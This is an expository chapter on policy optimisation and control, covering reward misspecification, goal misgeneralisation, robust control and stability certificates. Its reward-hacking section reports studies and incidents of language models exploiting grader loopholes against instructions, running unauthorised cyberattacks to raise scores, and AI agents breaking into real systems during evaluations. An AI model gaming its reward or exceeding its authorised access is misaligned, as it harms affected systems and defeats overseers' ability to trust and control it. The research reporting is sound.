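In reward hacking, a policy earns a high reward by exploiting a difference between the reward the designers wrote and the outcome they wanted. Designers often use a proxy reward because the intended outcome is hard to measure.

A benign landscape does not protect against a wrong reward. Suppose that, in the earlier one-state system xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ with u = −kx, squared control effort should be weighted ten times as heavily as squared deviation, but the designer leaves it out. The stated cost is 1/(2k − k²), which is convex and has its minimum at k = 1. The intended cost is (1 + 10k²)/(2k − k²). Gradient descent with small steps from k = 0.1 lowers the stated cost from 5.26 to 1. The intended cost first falls from 5.79 to 3.70, at k ≈ 0.27, and then rises to 11 at k = 1, so by the intended cost the final controller is worse than the initial one.

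Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents show the same pattern. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, and scored the results on the intended reward. Five proxies led to a drop in the intended reward, and four of these drops were sudden.

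In one traffic task, the agent drives cars that have to merge onto a highway. The intended reward favours short journeys, while the proxy favours a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks let the cars merge, but those with larger networks stop them on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never have to slow down. Suppose merging would slow 20 highway cars and one merging car to 28 metres per second. If the merging car instead stops and never arrives, the others can drive at 30, which raises the average speed from 28 to 28.6.

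In most of the tasks, the proxy and the intended reward were strongly correlated. Such a correlation describes the policies measured, and a strong optimiser may find a policy outside that range. Factors other than network size also mattered. When the traffic agent could choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the intended reward fell. In Riverraid, training for longer on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement eventually lowered the intended reward, although Pan and colleagues do not count this proxy among the five.

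More capability can also increase the intended reward. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the intended reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. All nine proxies were deliberate mistakes in simulated tasks, so the results are not evidence of how often real designers make such mistakes.

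*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of the same effect in language models that developers tune to human preferences. The learned reward is

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an answer really is and s is a spurious feature that raters happened to reward. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy is again proportional to the base model's probabilities times exp(r/λ). Suppose that users always accept answer A, which lacks the spurious feature (s = 0), and accept answer B, which has it (s = 1), half the time. With α = 0.6, the rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. If the base model gives both equal probability, users accept 75 per cent of its answers. Training lowers this to 63 per cent at λ = 0.1 and to 50 per cent at λ = 0.02. The weaker penalty allows the policy to come closer to the optimum of the learned reward,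 which makes the result worse.

### Reward hacking by language models

The automatic graders used in RLVR and similar training can have loopholes, and models learn to use them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a November 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's own training environments for coding later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check this on Claude, so Golechha and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models.

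In one version, the prompt described three loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway at most of the KL penalties tested. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One of the worst models gave misaligned responses in 12.8 per cent of cases on average across the tests, and in 65 per cent on a single test. But a control model, trained in the same way with the loopholes closed, also became somewhat more misaligned. The control model had first trained on synthetic documents about reward hacks, and in two of the four models such documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. The replication therefore confirms that reward hacking is easy to produce, but supports less strongly the claim that it causes general misalignment.

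Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model carried out unauthorised attacks to improve its score, which it never did before this training. In tests without a clear grader, it appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of reward seeking beyond the current task. They consider reward hacking in training a plausible contributor to recent real incidents. Because they chose environments with known loopholes, the experiment shows what heavy reward hacking can lead to, but not how common it is in ordinary training.

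OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. METR (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

Some researchers try to keep training away from such solutions without changing the reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of the parameter updates changed much more in runs that learned to hack the reward than in clean runs. The paper's method restricts the gradient to a small set of directions taken from a clean reference, which delayed hacking in mathematical reasoning tasks and better preserved performance. The hack remains an optimum of the reward, so the restriction has to hold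 throughout training.

### States that training never visits

A correct reward does not determine how a policy behaves in states that training never reaches. One example is a system with two state variables, A = diag(1, 1.2) and B = I. Without control, the first variable stays constant and the second grows by 20 per cent per step. The cost is the sum of squared state variables over 20 steps, with no penalty on control effort. The horizon is finite because the first variable would otherwise make the cost of K = 0 infinite. Training starts with K = 0, and every run begins at (1, 0).

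Under u = −Kx, the second column of K multiplies the second variable, which is zero throughout the first run, so that column has no effect on the cost and its gradient is zero. The lower entry of the first column could push the state off the first axis, but its gradient is also zero because pushing up and pushing down give the same cost. Only the upper-left entry changes, so the second variable stays at zero in later runs too. The slope for this entry starts at −420, and a single gradient step of size 1/420 raises the entry from 0 to 1. The controller then brings the state from (1, 0) to zero in one time step, which gives the lowest possible training cost.

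The trained controller does not stabilise the second variable. A push of 0.01 along the second axis grows to about 0.38 after 20 steps and about 15 after 40. More training does not help, because the gradient is exactly zero. A penalty on control effort would not help either, since the second column would still have no effect during training.

Starting half the runs at (1, 0.05) and half at (1, −0.05) solves the problem. The slope for the second variable's own gain is then about −355, because the uncontrolled growth magnifies the small deviation over the 20 time steps. The same single gradient step raises this gain to about 0.85, so the second variable shrinks by 65 per cent per time step.

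*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result behind the failure. If training starts from K = 0, the controller applies zero control in every state perpendicular to all the states visited during training. Performance in an unseen direction can therefore improve only if the system moves at least partly in that direction during some training run.

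Some systems do this on their own. If A is replaced by a matrix that swaps the two variables at every step, and all runs again start at (1, 0), the first, uncontrolled run visits both axes in turn. One gradient step of size 1/220 then cancels all motion from the first axis and 91 per cent of the motion from the second, although no run starts on the second axis. Training stops because the training cost is optimal. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of variables, in which the remaining error vanishes as the runs get longer.

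In this control problem, many controllers have the same optimal training cost, and a training method's tendency to select some of them over others is its implicit bias. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero selects the solution with the smallest norm. Here, the optimal controller with the smallest norm does nothing in the unseen direction. Policy gradient selects a better controller with a larger norm, because it also learns from the states the system passes through. For randomly drawn systems, Razin and colleagues prove only that the first step brings some improvement on average, with step sizes that become extremely small for long runs.

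Razin and colleagues also trained neural-network controllers for a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadcopter. Untrained controllers let both machines fall, so early runs passed through positions below the start. After training, the controllers handled unseen starts at lower heights almost perfectly. To check that this was not inevitable, they changed the objective to produce controllers that did well from the training starts but badly from the unseen ones. A designer who looked only at the training cost could not have told the two kinds of controller apart.

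The third premise does hold in the standard LQR problem, where control effort has a positive cost and the start states span all directions, because the single optimal controller is optimal from every start state.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

The linear controller fails in the unseen direction by doing nothing, whereas a neural policy can do something skilful but unwanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. Their formal definition requires that the agent's reward in the new environment is low and that its behaviour is more probable under a model of agents that optimise some reward than under a model of arbitrary policies.

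Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. The reward was correct, but reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same in every training level, so the gradient could not favour either goal, just as it could not set the second column of K.

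When the coin's position was random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it far less often. A maze task needed more variety. Its goal was at a random position inside a region in the upper right corner, and agents kept using location as a guide until this region was quite large.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal is not equivalent to the right one during training. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned points only for opening them. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, agents often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed the reward.

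*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms related to reward hacking, but the two call for different remedies. A better reward can remove a loophole, but in CoinRun the problem was in the training levels, not the reward. Greater competence does not necessarily help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a biased estimate of the reward. Improving the world model makes the agent less clumsy in new situations, but may also make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

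Stopping near the optimum makes the problem worse. Suppose the coin lies away from the end in 0.1 per cent of the training levels. A policy that always goes to the end then loses at most 0.1 per cent of the possible return, so a training run within 1 per cent of the optimum may have learned to reach either the coin or the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average return, but not when it minimises the largest shortfall in return on any level.

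Safety tests also cover a limited set of situations. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested models on an exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether it was a simulation. Anthropic did not trace the incidents to a single cause in training, so they are better evidence about the limits of testing than about reward hacking.

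### When a small change in reward switches the policy

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a small change in the reward can abruptly change the optimal policy, so a nearly correct reward does not guarantee nearly correct behaviour. The optimal action values change gradually, differing by at most δ/(1 − γ) between two rewards that differ by at most δ everywhere. But the best action can still switch, because when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small bonus for one makes it the only best choice.

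Suppose that actions a₁ and a₂ tie in some state and that the chosen optimal policy takes a₁. Xu raises the value of a₂ by a small amount ε, then works backwards to find a reward that produces the new values. This step uses the Bellman equation, which links each action's value to its reward and to the values of the next states. The new reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, yet its optimal policy must take a₂.

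The result assumes discounted rewards, a finite number of tied actions, and some continuity conditions that always hold for finite sets of states and actions. If instead the best action is unique in every state for all rewards close to the original, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward. For a finite problem, the bound on the values also implies that if the best action's value exceeds every other action's by at least Δ in every state, no reward change smaller than Δ(1 − γ)/2 can alter the optimal policy. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, this threshold is only 0.0005.

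Xu applies the argument to language models. If only the final answer earns a reward, a sound derivation and a fabricated one can receive the same reward, and a small bonus for brevity may then determine which scores higher. Designers can also use such bonuses to favour the behaviour they want.

The theorem compares exact optima, which training may not reach. In the earlier softmax example with two actions, cutting the difference in reward from 1 to 0.001 makes gradient flow 1,000 times slower, so a short run moves the policy only slightly towards the optimum. A switch between tied actions also loses little return under the original reward, at most 2δ/(1 − γ) if the original and new rewards differ by at most δ. The switch is therefore dangerous mainly when the reward omits something that distinguishes the two actions. Xu presents the theory as a unified explanation of deceptive reasoning,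 sycophancy and other failures, but showing that ties can produce such changes does not show that they caused these failures.

Entropy regularisation removes the discontinuity. At temperature τ = 0.1, a difference of 0.001 between two action values changes the probabilities from 50 per cent each to about 50.2 and 49.8. At τ = 0.0001, the same difference gives the better action a probability of 99.995 per cent. A higher temperature makes the policy more stable but reduces its reward, as described earlier.

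### Whether a benign landscape is safer

A benign landscape improves safety mainly by making training more repeatable. If every run approaches the same optimum, the result depends on the reward and the training states, not on the random seed. An engineer can test one controller thoroughly and expect the next run to produce nearly the same one. A mistake in the reward then tends to affect every run, which makes it easier to find than a fault that appears in one run out of ten.

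This benefit extends only to behaviour that the training cost determines. In the example with A = diag(1, 1.2), suppose that the second variable's own gain starts at a random value instead of zero. Training never changes this gain, so policies from different runs can have the same optimal training cost but respond differently to the second variable. Repeatable behaviour can also be wrong, as when the agents of Langosco and colleagues learned the same unintended goals with different random seeds.

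But a benign landscape also makes it easier for training to reach the optimum of a wrong reward. Plateaus and poor coverage can hide a loophole just as they hide a good solution. In the replication by Golechha and colleagues, two of the four models learned the hacks when the prompt described the loopholes, but never when they knew of them only from earlier training documents. Without the description, the models probably hardly ever tried the hacks, so there was almost no reward to learn from. Better exploration would remove this protection. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language models on small grid-world problems designed for safety research, found that reinforcement learning did not correct reward hacking. It suggests that better exploration and better assignment of credit to individual actions may not be enough to correct it either.

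For a linear controller with a well-understood cost, the benefit of repeatability probably outweighs this risk. That is less likely for language-model agents, because their graders are harder to get right and Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. But a difficult landscape is not a dependable safeguard. In the example with the missing control cost, stopping at a plateau at k = 0.27 would have left a much better controller than the one at k = 1, but stopping at k = 0.02 would have given an intended cost of about 25. A designer who knew where training should stop could correct the cost instead.

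## Robustness, constraints and stability certificates

A controller can fail even if its cost function is right and its training covered every relevant state, because the real machine always differs a little from the training system. A controller that is optimal for the training system may be unstable on the real machine. Engineers guard against this through the training objective and by checking the controller.

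### A fragile optimum

A stability margin measures how far some property of a control loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. For the gain margin, that property is the strength of the actuator. Suppose the actuator applies m·u when the controller outputs u, and m = 1 in the designer's model. The gain margin is the range of m around 1 in which the loop remains stable.

John Doyle showed in 1978 that an LQG-optimal controller can have arbitrarily small margins. His example is the two-state system whose extreme curvatures came up earlier:

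dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w, y = x₁ + v.

The noise w has intensity σ, the noise v has intensity 1, and the cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². For m = 1, the two Riccati equations give K = (α, α) and L = (β, β)ᵀ, with α = 2 + √(4 + q) and β = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop is stable only if all coefficients of its characteristic polynomial are positive. The two lowest are

1 − (m − 1)αβ and α + β − 4 + 2(m − 1)αβ,

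so stability requires

1 − (α + β − 4)/(2αβ) < m < 1 + 1/(αβ).

For q = σ = 60, both α and β are 10, and the optimal loop is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.01, so an actuator that is 2 per cent too strong makes it unstable. For q = σ = 10,000, the upper limit is about 1.0001. The same gain K, applied to the true state instead of an estimate, would tolerate any m above 0.2 when α = 10. The fragility comes from the Kalman filter, which predicts the effect of each action on the assumption that m = 1.

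A benign landscape does not prevent this fragility. The LQG cost averages over noise, but every run has m = 1, so the cost contains no information about other values of m. A gradient method that reaches the global optimum reaches this fragile controller. Hu and Zheng (2022), in *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control*, therefore argue for making robustness an explicit constraint of the search.

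### The worst disturbance instead of the average one

H-infinity control considers worst-case disturbances instead of random noise. The system starts at zero and follows xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, where the disturbances wₜ can be any sequence with Σ‖wₜ‖² ≤ 1. The cost J∞(K) is the square root of the largest Σ(xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ) that such a sequence can cause. J∞(K) equals the closed loop's largest amplification at any frequency.

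In the one-state example xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ with u = −kx and Q = R = 1,

J∞(k) = √(1 + k²)/k for k ≤ 1, and √(1 + k²)/(2 − k) for 1 ≤ k < 2.

The worst disturbance is a slow, steady push when k is below 1 and one that alternates in sign at every step when k is above 1. The worst-case amplification is lowest at k = 1, where it equals √2. It is 1.90 at the LQR optimum, k = 0.618, so gradient descent on the average cost from k = 1 would make the controller steadily less robust.

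The amplification also determines how much model error the loop is guaranteed to tolerate. As Hu and colleagues explain, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability under any unmodelled effect that feeds states and actions back as disturbances with an amplification below 1/J∞. The effect may be nonlinear or change over time. An actuator that applies mu instead of u adds the disturbance (m − 1)u, so the guarantee covers |m − 1| < 0.71 at k = 1 and |m − 1| < 0.53 at k = 0.618. Both gains tolerate more than this, since this system is stable whenever mk lies between 0 and 2.

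### Descent on a cost with kinks

At k = 1 the slope of J∞ jumps from −0.71 to 2.12, so the gradient does not shrink near the optimum. Starting from k = 0.99, two gradient steps with step size 0.1 move k to 1.06 and then to 0.82, and the cost rises from 1.42 to 1.56 and then to 1.58. Kinks like this are typical of H-infinity problems because the cost is a maximum over frequencies, and the frequency that attains the maximum can switch as k changes.

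A different definition of stationary point is therefore needed. The Clarke subdifferential at K contains all limits of gradients at points approaching K, together with all weighted averages of those limits. K is Clarke stationary if this set contains zero. At k = 1 the set is the interval from −0.71 to 2.12, so the minimum is Clarke stationary. The condition is weak in general, since the maximum of −|x| also satisfies it.

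Xingang Guo and Bin Hu proved in 2022 that, for controllers that observe the full state, every Clarke stationary point of J∞ is globally optimal. This follows from two properties of the cost. The first, which Zheng, Pai and Tang (2023) call subdifferential regularity in *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I*, rules out peaks like that of −|x| and ensures that the cost has no downhill direction at a Clarke stationary point. The second, hidden convexity, gives every suboptimal controller a curve along which the cost immediately falls, so no suboptimal controller can be Clarke stationary.

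With partial observations, Zheng and colleagues prove the same for all non-degenerate controllers, meaning those with an exact counterpart in the convex problem of extended convex lifting. They also identify a class of Clarke stationary points that may be degenerate and suboptimal. The 2026 proof that full-order LQG has no spurious local minima does not apply directly to J∞, because it uses second derivatives, which do not exist at the kinks of J∞.

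Hu and Zheng showed that, as in LQG, the full-order controllers with amplification below a given γ form at most two connected pieces, and that if there are two, both contain the same behaviours. This result does not rule out suboptimal stationary points within a piece.

Guo and Hu's convergence proof uses the Goldstein subgradient method, which handles kinks by taking all gradients within a distance δ of K. The method finds the shortest vector g among the weighted averages of these gradients. If g is zero, K is nearly stationary at that scale, and the method reduces δ. Otherwise it moves K by the distance δ in the direction −g.

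This step always lowers the cost. By a mean value theorem for such functions, the change in cost is −δ(ξ·g)/‖g‖ for some ξ in the same set of averages. Since g is the shortest vector in a convex set, ξ·g is at least ‖g‖². Hence

J∞(next) ≤ J∞(K) − δ‖g‖.

From k = 0.9 with δ = 0.05, the shortest vector g is −0.80, and the cost falls by 0.043, compared with a guaranteed decrease of 0.040. At k = 0.99, the neighbourhood contains slopes of both signs, so g is zero and the method shrinks δ instead of moving k back and forth. In the state-feedback problem, J∞ tends to infinity at the stability boundary, as the LQR cost does. If δ is smaller than the distance from the initial sublevel set to that boundary, every iterate remains stabilising.

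### Updates that preserve a robustness bound

Minimising only the worst case can be costly. In the example, the gain k = 1 raises the average cost from 1.618 to 2. Mixed design instead minimises an upper bound on the average cost among controllers with J∞ < γ. Its equation for the future cost resembles the one for LQR:

P = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀP̃(A − BK), with P̃ = (P⁻¹ − I/γ²)⁻¹.

P̃ is larger than P because it accounts for the adversary's next disturbance. The objective is to minimise the trace of P. The table compares the resulting controller for γ = 2 with the other two.

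| Design for the one-state example | Gain k | Average cost | Worst-case amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| Mixed, γ = 2 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| H-infinity | 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

The mixed cost stays finite where J∞ reaches γ, so it does not act as a barrier against crossing that limit. Even so, Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar proved in 2021 that natural gradient and Gauss-Newton updates with suitable fixed step sizes keep J∞ below γ without an explicit check. They called this implicit regularisation.

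It works because the old P remains a valid certificate for the new controller. A controller satisfies the bound if some P is at least as large, in every direction, as the right-hand side of the equation above, with suitable care about equality. Keep P fixed and change K by D. With E_K and G defined as for LQR but with P̃ in place of P_K, the right-hand side changes by

DᵀE_K + E_KᵀD + DᵀGD.

For the natural gradient, D = −2αE_K, and the change is −4αE_Kᵀ(I − αG)E_K, which is negative semidefinite if α is at most 1/‖G‖. For Gauss-Newton with α = ½, the change is −E_KᵀG⁻¹E_K, which is also negative semidefinite.

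The plain gradient has D = −2αE_KΣ_K, where Σ_K is now the mixed problem's weighting matrix. To first order, the change is −2α(Σ_KE_KᵀE_K + E_KᵀE_KΣ_K), which can be positive in some directions. For example, if Σ_K = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and E_KᵀE_K = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], the bracketed sum has eigenvalues of about 2.35 and −0.35. The trace of P can then fall while the old certificate fails in one direction. Another certificate may still exist, but the proof no longer establishes one.

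Even with one state, the plain gradient can overshoot. For γ = 2, the bound allows gains between 0.577 and 1.214. From k = 0.6, a natural gradient step of size 0.2 leads to k = 1, which is inside this range. A plain gradient step of the same size leads to k = 1.71, which is outside it. The system is still stable at that gain, but it amplifies the worst disturbance by a factor of 6.9. Smaller steps would avoid this here, but the plain gradient grows without limit near the boundary, so no fixed step size is safe from every starting point. The natural gradient can use a step size of 0.06 everywhere in the range.

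These guarantees require an initial controller that already meets the bound, which is a stricter condition than stabilising the system. They also assume exact updates, and an estimation error can make a controller near the bound violate it.

### Training on a family of systems

Robotics engineers use domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many variants of a system, more often than H-infinity control. If the training variants had included m = 1.02, Doyle's fragile controller would have had infinite cost. But this protection is reliable only for the sampled variants, whereas the small-gain theorem covers every disturbance effect below a stated size.

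A single linear gain may be unable to stabilise the whole family. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* gives the example xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Under u = kx, stability requires |a + k| < 1, and no k satisfies this for both values. The policy uₜ = −0.21xₜ₋₁ stabilises both, because the roots of its characteristic equation, λ² − aλ + 0.21 = 0, have magnitudes of about 0.85 and 0.25 for either sign of a. One past state is no longer enough to stabilise both systems once |a| reaches 2.

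The paper's algorithm therefore adds memory gradually. It uses discount annealing to look for a controller that stabilises all sampled systems, and adds another past state to the policy whenever the discount factor stops rising. In a test with ten linearised pendulums, whose masses and lengths ranged from 0.5 to 5, the cost began to fall substantially only once the policy used five states, including the current one.

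For a = ±2, a policy that used the last five states reached a cost of 5.1, while a general controller with a shorter but adjustable internal memory reached 21.8 and trained less stably. The history policy is a special case of a controller with enough internal memory, so its advantage comes from an easier search rather than a richer policy class.

The paper's convergence theorem, which relies on the gradient domination result described earlier, explains little of this benefit. It requires the systems to be similar and the initial policy's cost to be within a factor of 8 of the best cost. The permitted difference between systems shrinks as the history gets longer, although longer histories are useful because they can handle greater differences. The theorem also concerns the average over the sampled systems, so covering the whole family requires enough samples.

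No linear controller, however much memory it has, can stabilise xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + buₜ for both b = 1.1 and b = −1.1. At λ = 1, the characteristic polynomials for the two values of b have opposite signs or are both zero, so at least one has a real root of 1 or more. A nonlinear policy could infer the sign of b from the direction in which the state moves after an action. Neural networks with memory can represent such policies, but the theorem does not cover them.

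### Constraints on average cost

Robustness is one constraint among many that designers may want. A constrained Markov decision process has a return J_r and a separate safety cost J_c, such as the expected number of collisions. The task is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b. The Lagrangian turns the constraint into a price λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b).

For a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, maximising the Lagrangian L over policies is an unconstrained problem with reward r − λc, so the earlier landscape results apply. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this maximum. The minimum is at least the best return achievable under the constraint, and the difference between the two is the duality gap.

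Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded, some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, and the search covers all stochastic policies. The mixing of visits that made superlevel sets connected also makes the set of achievable pairs (J_c, J_r) convex, even though neither function is convex in the policy. A straight line therefore touches this set at the constrained optimum, and its slope gives the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

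A restricted policy class can have a duality gap. Suppose that a fast action has a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1, a slow action has neither, and the expected safety cost can be at most b = 0.3. The best stochastic policy acts fast with probability p = 0.3 and earns 0.3. The only deterministic policy that meets the constraint always acts slowly and earns 0, but the dual value is still 0.3. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap in terms of how closely the network class can approximate an arbitrary policy.

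A zero duality gap also does not determine which policy an algorithm should use. At the optimal multiplier in this example, λ = 1, the Lagrangian is 0.3 for every p. The best response is to always act fast when λ is below 1 and to never act fast when λ is above 1. An algorithm that recomputes the best response after every small change in λ therefore switches between p = 1 and p = 0. It acts fast in about 30 per cent of rounds, so the average satisfies the constraint, but each individual policy either exceeds the limit more than threefold or gets no reward.

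Primal-dual natural gradient methods change the policy gradually and raise the Lagrange multiplier λ whenever the policy violates the constraint. For softmax policies with exact gradients, Dongsheng Ding and colleagues showed in 2020 that the average gap in return and the average violation both shrink like 1/√T after T updates, though the individual policies need not converge. In the example, with very small, equal step sizes for the policy and the multiplier and a start at p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, p cycles between 8 and 62 per cent forever, averaging exactly 30 per cent over each cycle. An entropy bonus damps the cycle so that p settles at 0.3, but some policies along the way still violate the constraint.

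The constraint also limits only an expected cost, so it allows rare serious accidents. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* that primal-dual and trust-region methods typically do not ensure safety along individual trajectories during training.

Their alternative, SCPO, starts from a safe but conservative backup controller and adds a neural network whose output is initially zero. Let g(θ) ≤ 0 express a safety requirement. If g is ℓ-smooth, a parameter change Δ is safe whenever

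g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ + (ℓ/2)‖Δ‖² ≤ 0.

SCPO replaces each proposed gradient step with the closest step that satisfies a stricter version of this inequality, built from recent parameter changes and their measured safety. For example, if g = −0.2, the slope along the proposed step is 1, and ℓ = 2, the inequality shortens a step of length 0.5 to 0.17. If the initial policy is safe and every projection succeeds, all accepted policies are safe by induction.

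The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate of ℓ and of the safety assessment. Cao and colleagues estimate ℓ from observed changes and assess safety on a chosen set of scenarios rather than verifying it completely. The algorithm also has to run the unprojected policy to measure its safety, so training is best done in a simulator, where an unsafe trial is harmless.

### Lyapunov and contraction certificates

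A Lyapunov function V makes it possible to prove stability without following every trajectory to its end. V is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step along a trajectory. If the decrease holds on a region that contains the whole set where V < c, then every trajectory that starts in that set stays there and converges to the target.

In the earlier cubic system, each step multiplies the state by 1 − k + x². If 0 < k < 2, then V = x² decreases from any nonzero state exactly when x² < k. For the gain k = 0.618, this certifies the whole region from which the state returns to zero. The proof uses only the controller and the dynamics, so a policy from a spurious local optimum can pass this test and a globally optimal one can fail it.

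For a neural controller, both V and the proof are harder to find. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a controller and a second network for V together. Joint training from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate an LQR controller. A mixed-integer program then searches each cell of the region for a state where V might not decrease. They add any such state to the training data and repeat the process.

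One of their networks satisfies gradient domination by construction, but this property concerns V as a function of the state and is unrelated to the landscape over controller parameters. On an inverted pendulum, that network gave an average certified area of 821, compared with 324 for a quadratic V. On a path-tracking task, the quadratic V certified a larger area, 56 compared with 24. The method does not prove convergence to the exact target state, because it excludes a small neighbourhood of the target where the decrease in V is too small to verify numerically.

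Contraction is a stronger property that also supports tracking a moving target. It requires the distance between any two nearby trajectories, as measured by a learned metric, to shrink at a fixed exponential rate. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained such a metric and a controller for a ten-state quadrotor model in under 11 minutes. Their program bounds every entry of a matrix over a box of states and then checks the extreme cases. A theorem reduces the number of cases from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰.

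The certified box extends 10 units either way in each position coordinate and 22.5 degrees either way in roll and pitch. Trajectories that start in the box can leave it, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Some simulated trajectories did leave, but the controller brought them back. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple bound on which starting states provably lead to trajectories that stay inside. Around a hovering state, the bound gives a radius of only about 0.06, which is the distance to the roll and pitch limits (22.5 degrees, or 0.39 radians) divided by √50. The true set of safe starting states may be much larger.

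In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing a model. They run the policy M times for T steps each and check whether the change in V, plus a small multiple α₃ of the state's clipped squared length, averages −ε or less per step. Their theorem converts this average into a probability that the system is stable.

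As stated, however, the theorem's conditions cannot all hold. The average decrease over a run is at most the initial value of V divided by T. If α₂c̄ is the largest possible value of V, then ε ≤ α₂c̄/T, so T can be at most α₂c̄/ε. But the theorem also requires T to be at least (α₂ + α₃)c̄/ε, which is larger. With the published settings, this requirement would mean runs of at least 150,000 steps instead of the 250 used. The learned controller did stabilise a simulated cart-pole from several starts where ordinary REINFORCE did not, but this test does not guarantee stability.

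| Method | Systems tested | Region covered | What it needs | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | two, with 2 state variables each | average areas of 821 and 24 | equations of the system | formal, except near the target |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | quadrotor, 10 state variables | a stated box | equations of the system | formal while trajectories stay in the box |
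| Cao and colleagues | regression task and double integrator | region of the backup controller, checked on sampled scenarios | simulator and certified backup | conditional on the scenarios and smoothness estimates |
| Han and colleagues | cart-pole, 4 state variables | starts that occur in the data | recorded runs | intended as statistical, but with incompatible conditions |

### Outside the reach of a certificate

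A formal certificate applies to the model in the proof. Doyle's controller has a valid Lyapunov function at m = 1, as every stable linear loop does, but becomes unstable at m = 1.02. A certificate can cover such modelling errors only if the Lyapunov function decreases for every model in a stated range. A certificate also cannot correct a wrong objective, because the system may return reliably to a badly chosen target.

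Verification also becomes harder as systems grow. The contraction method needs 1,024 checks for ten state variables and would need about 10¹⁵ for fifty, though structure in the dynamics might reduce this number. Verifying a policy that acts on camera images would also require a model of the images the camera produces.

None of these methods applies to open-ended language-model agents. Such an agent's environment includes websites, other programs and people, and no one has equations for them. A conversation or a software project has no target state to which it should return, and there is no agreed function that decreases as the agent behaves well. Developers can still prove narrower facts about particular outputs and permissions, for example that a program written by the agent meets a formal specification or that an access rule blocks a certain command, but these proofs do not cover the policy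 itself.

Statistical testing is still possible, since it needs neither equations nor a small state. If an agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate on the tested distribution of tasks is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The bound applies only to tasks from that distribution and to failures that the test can detect, and an agent in open-ended use soon meets tasks outside the distribution.
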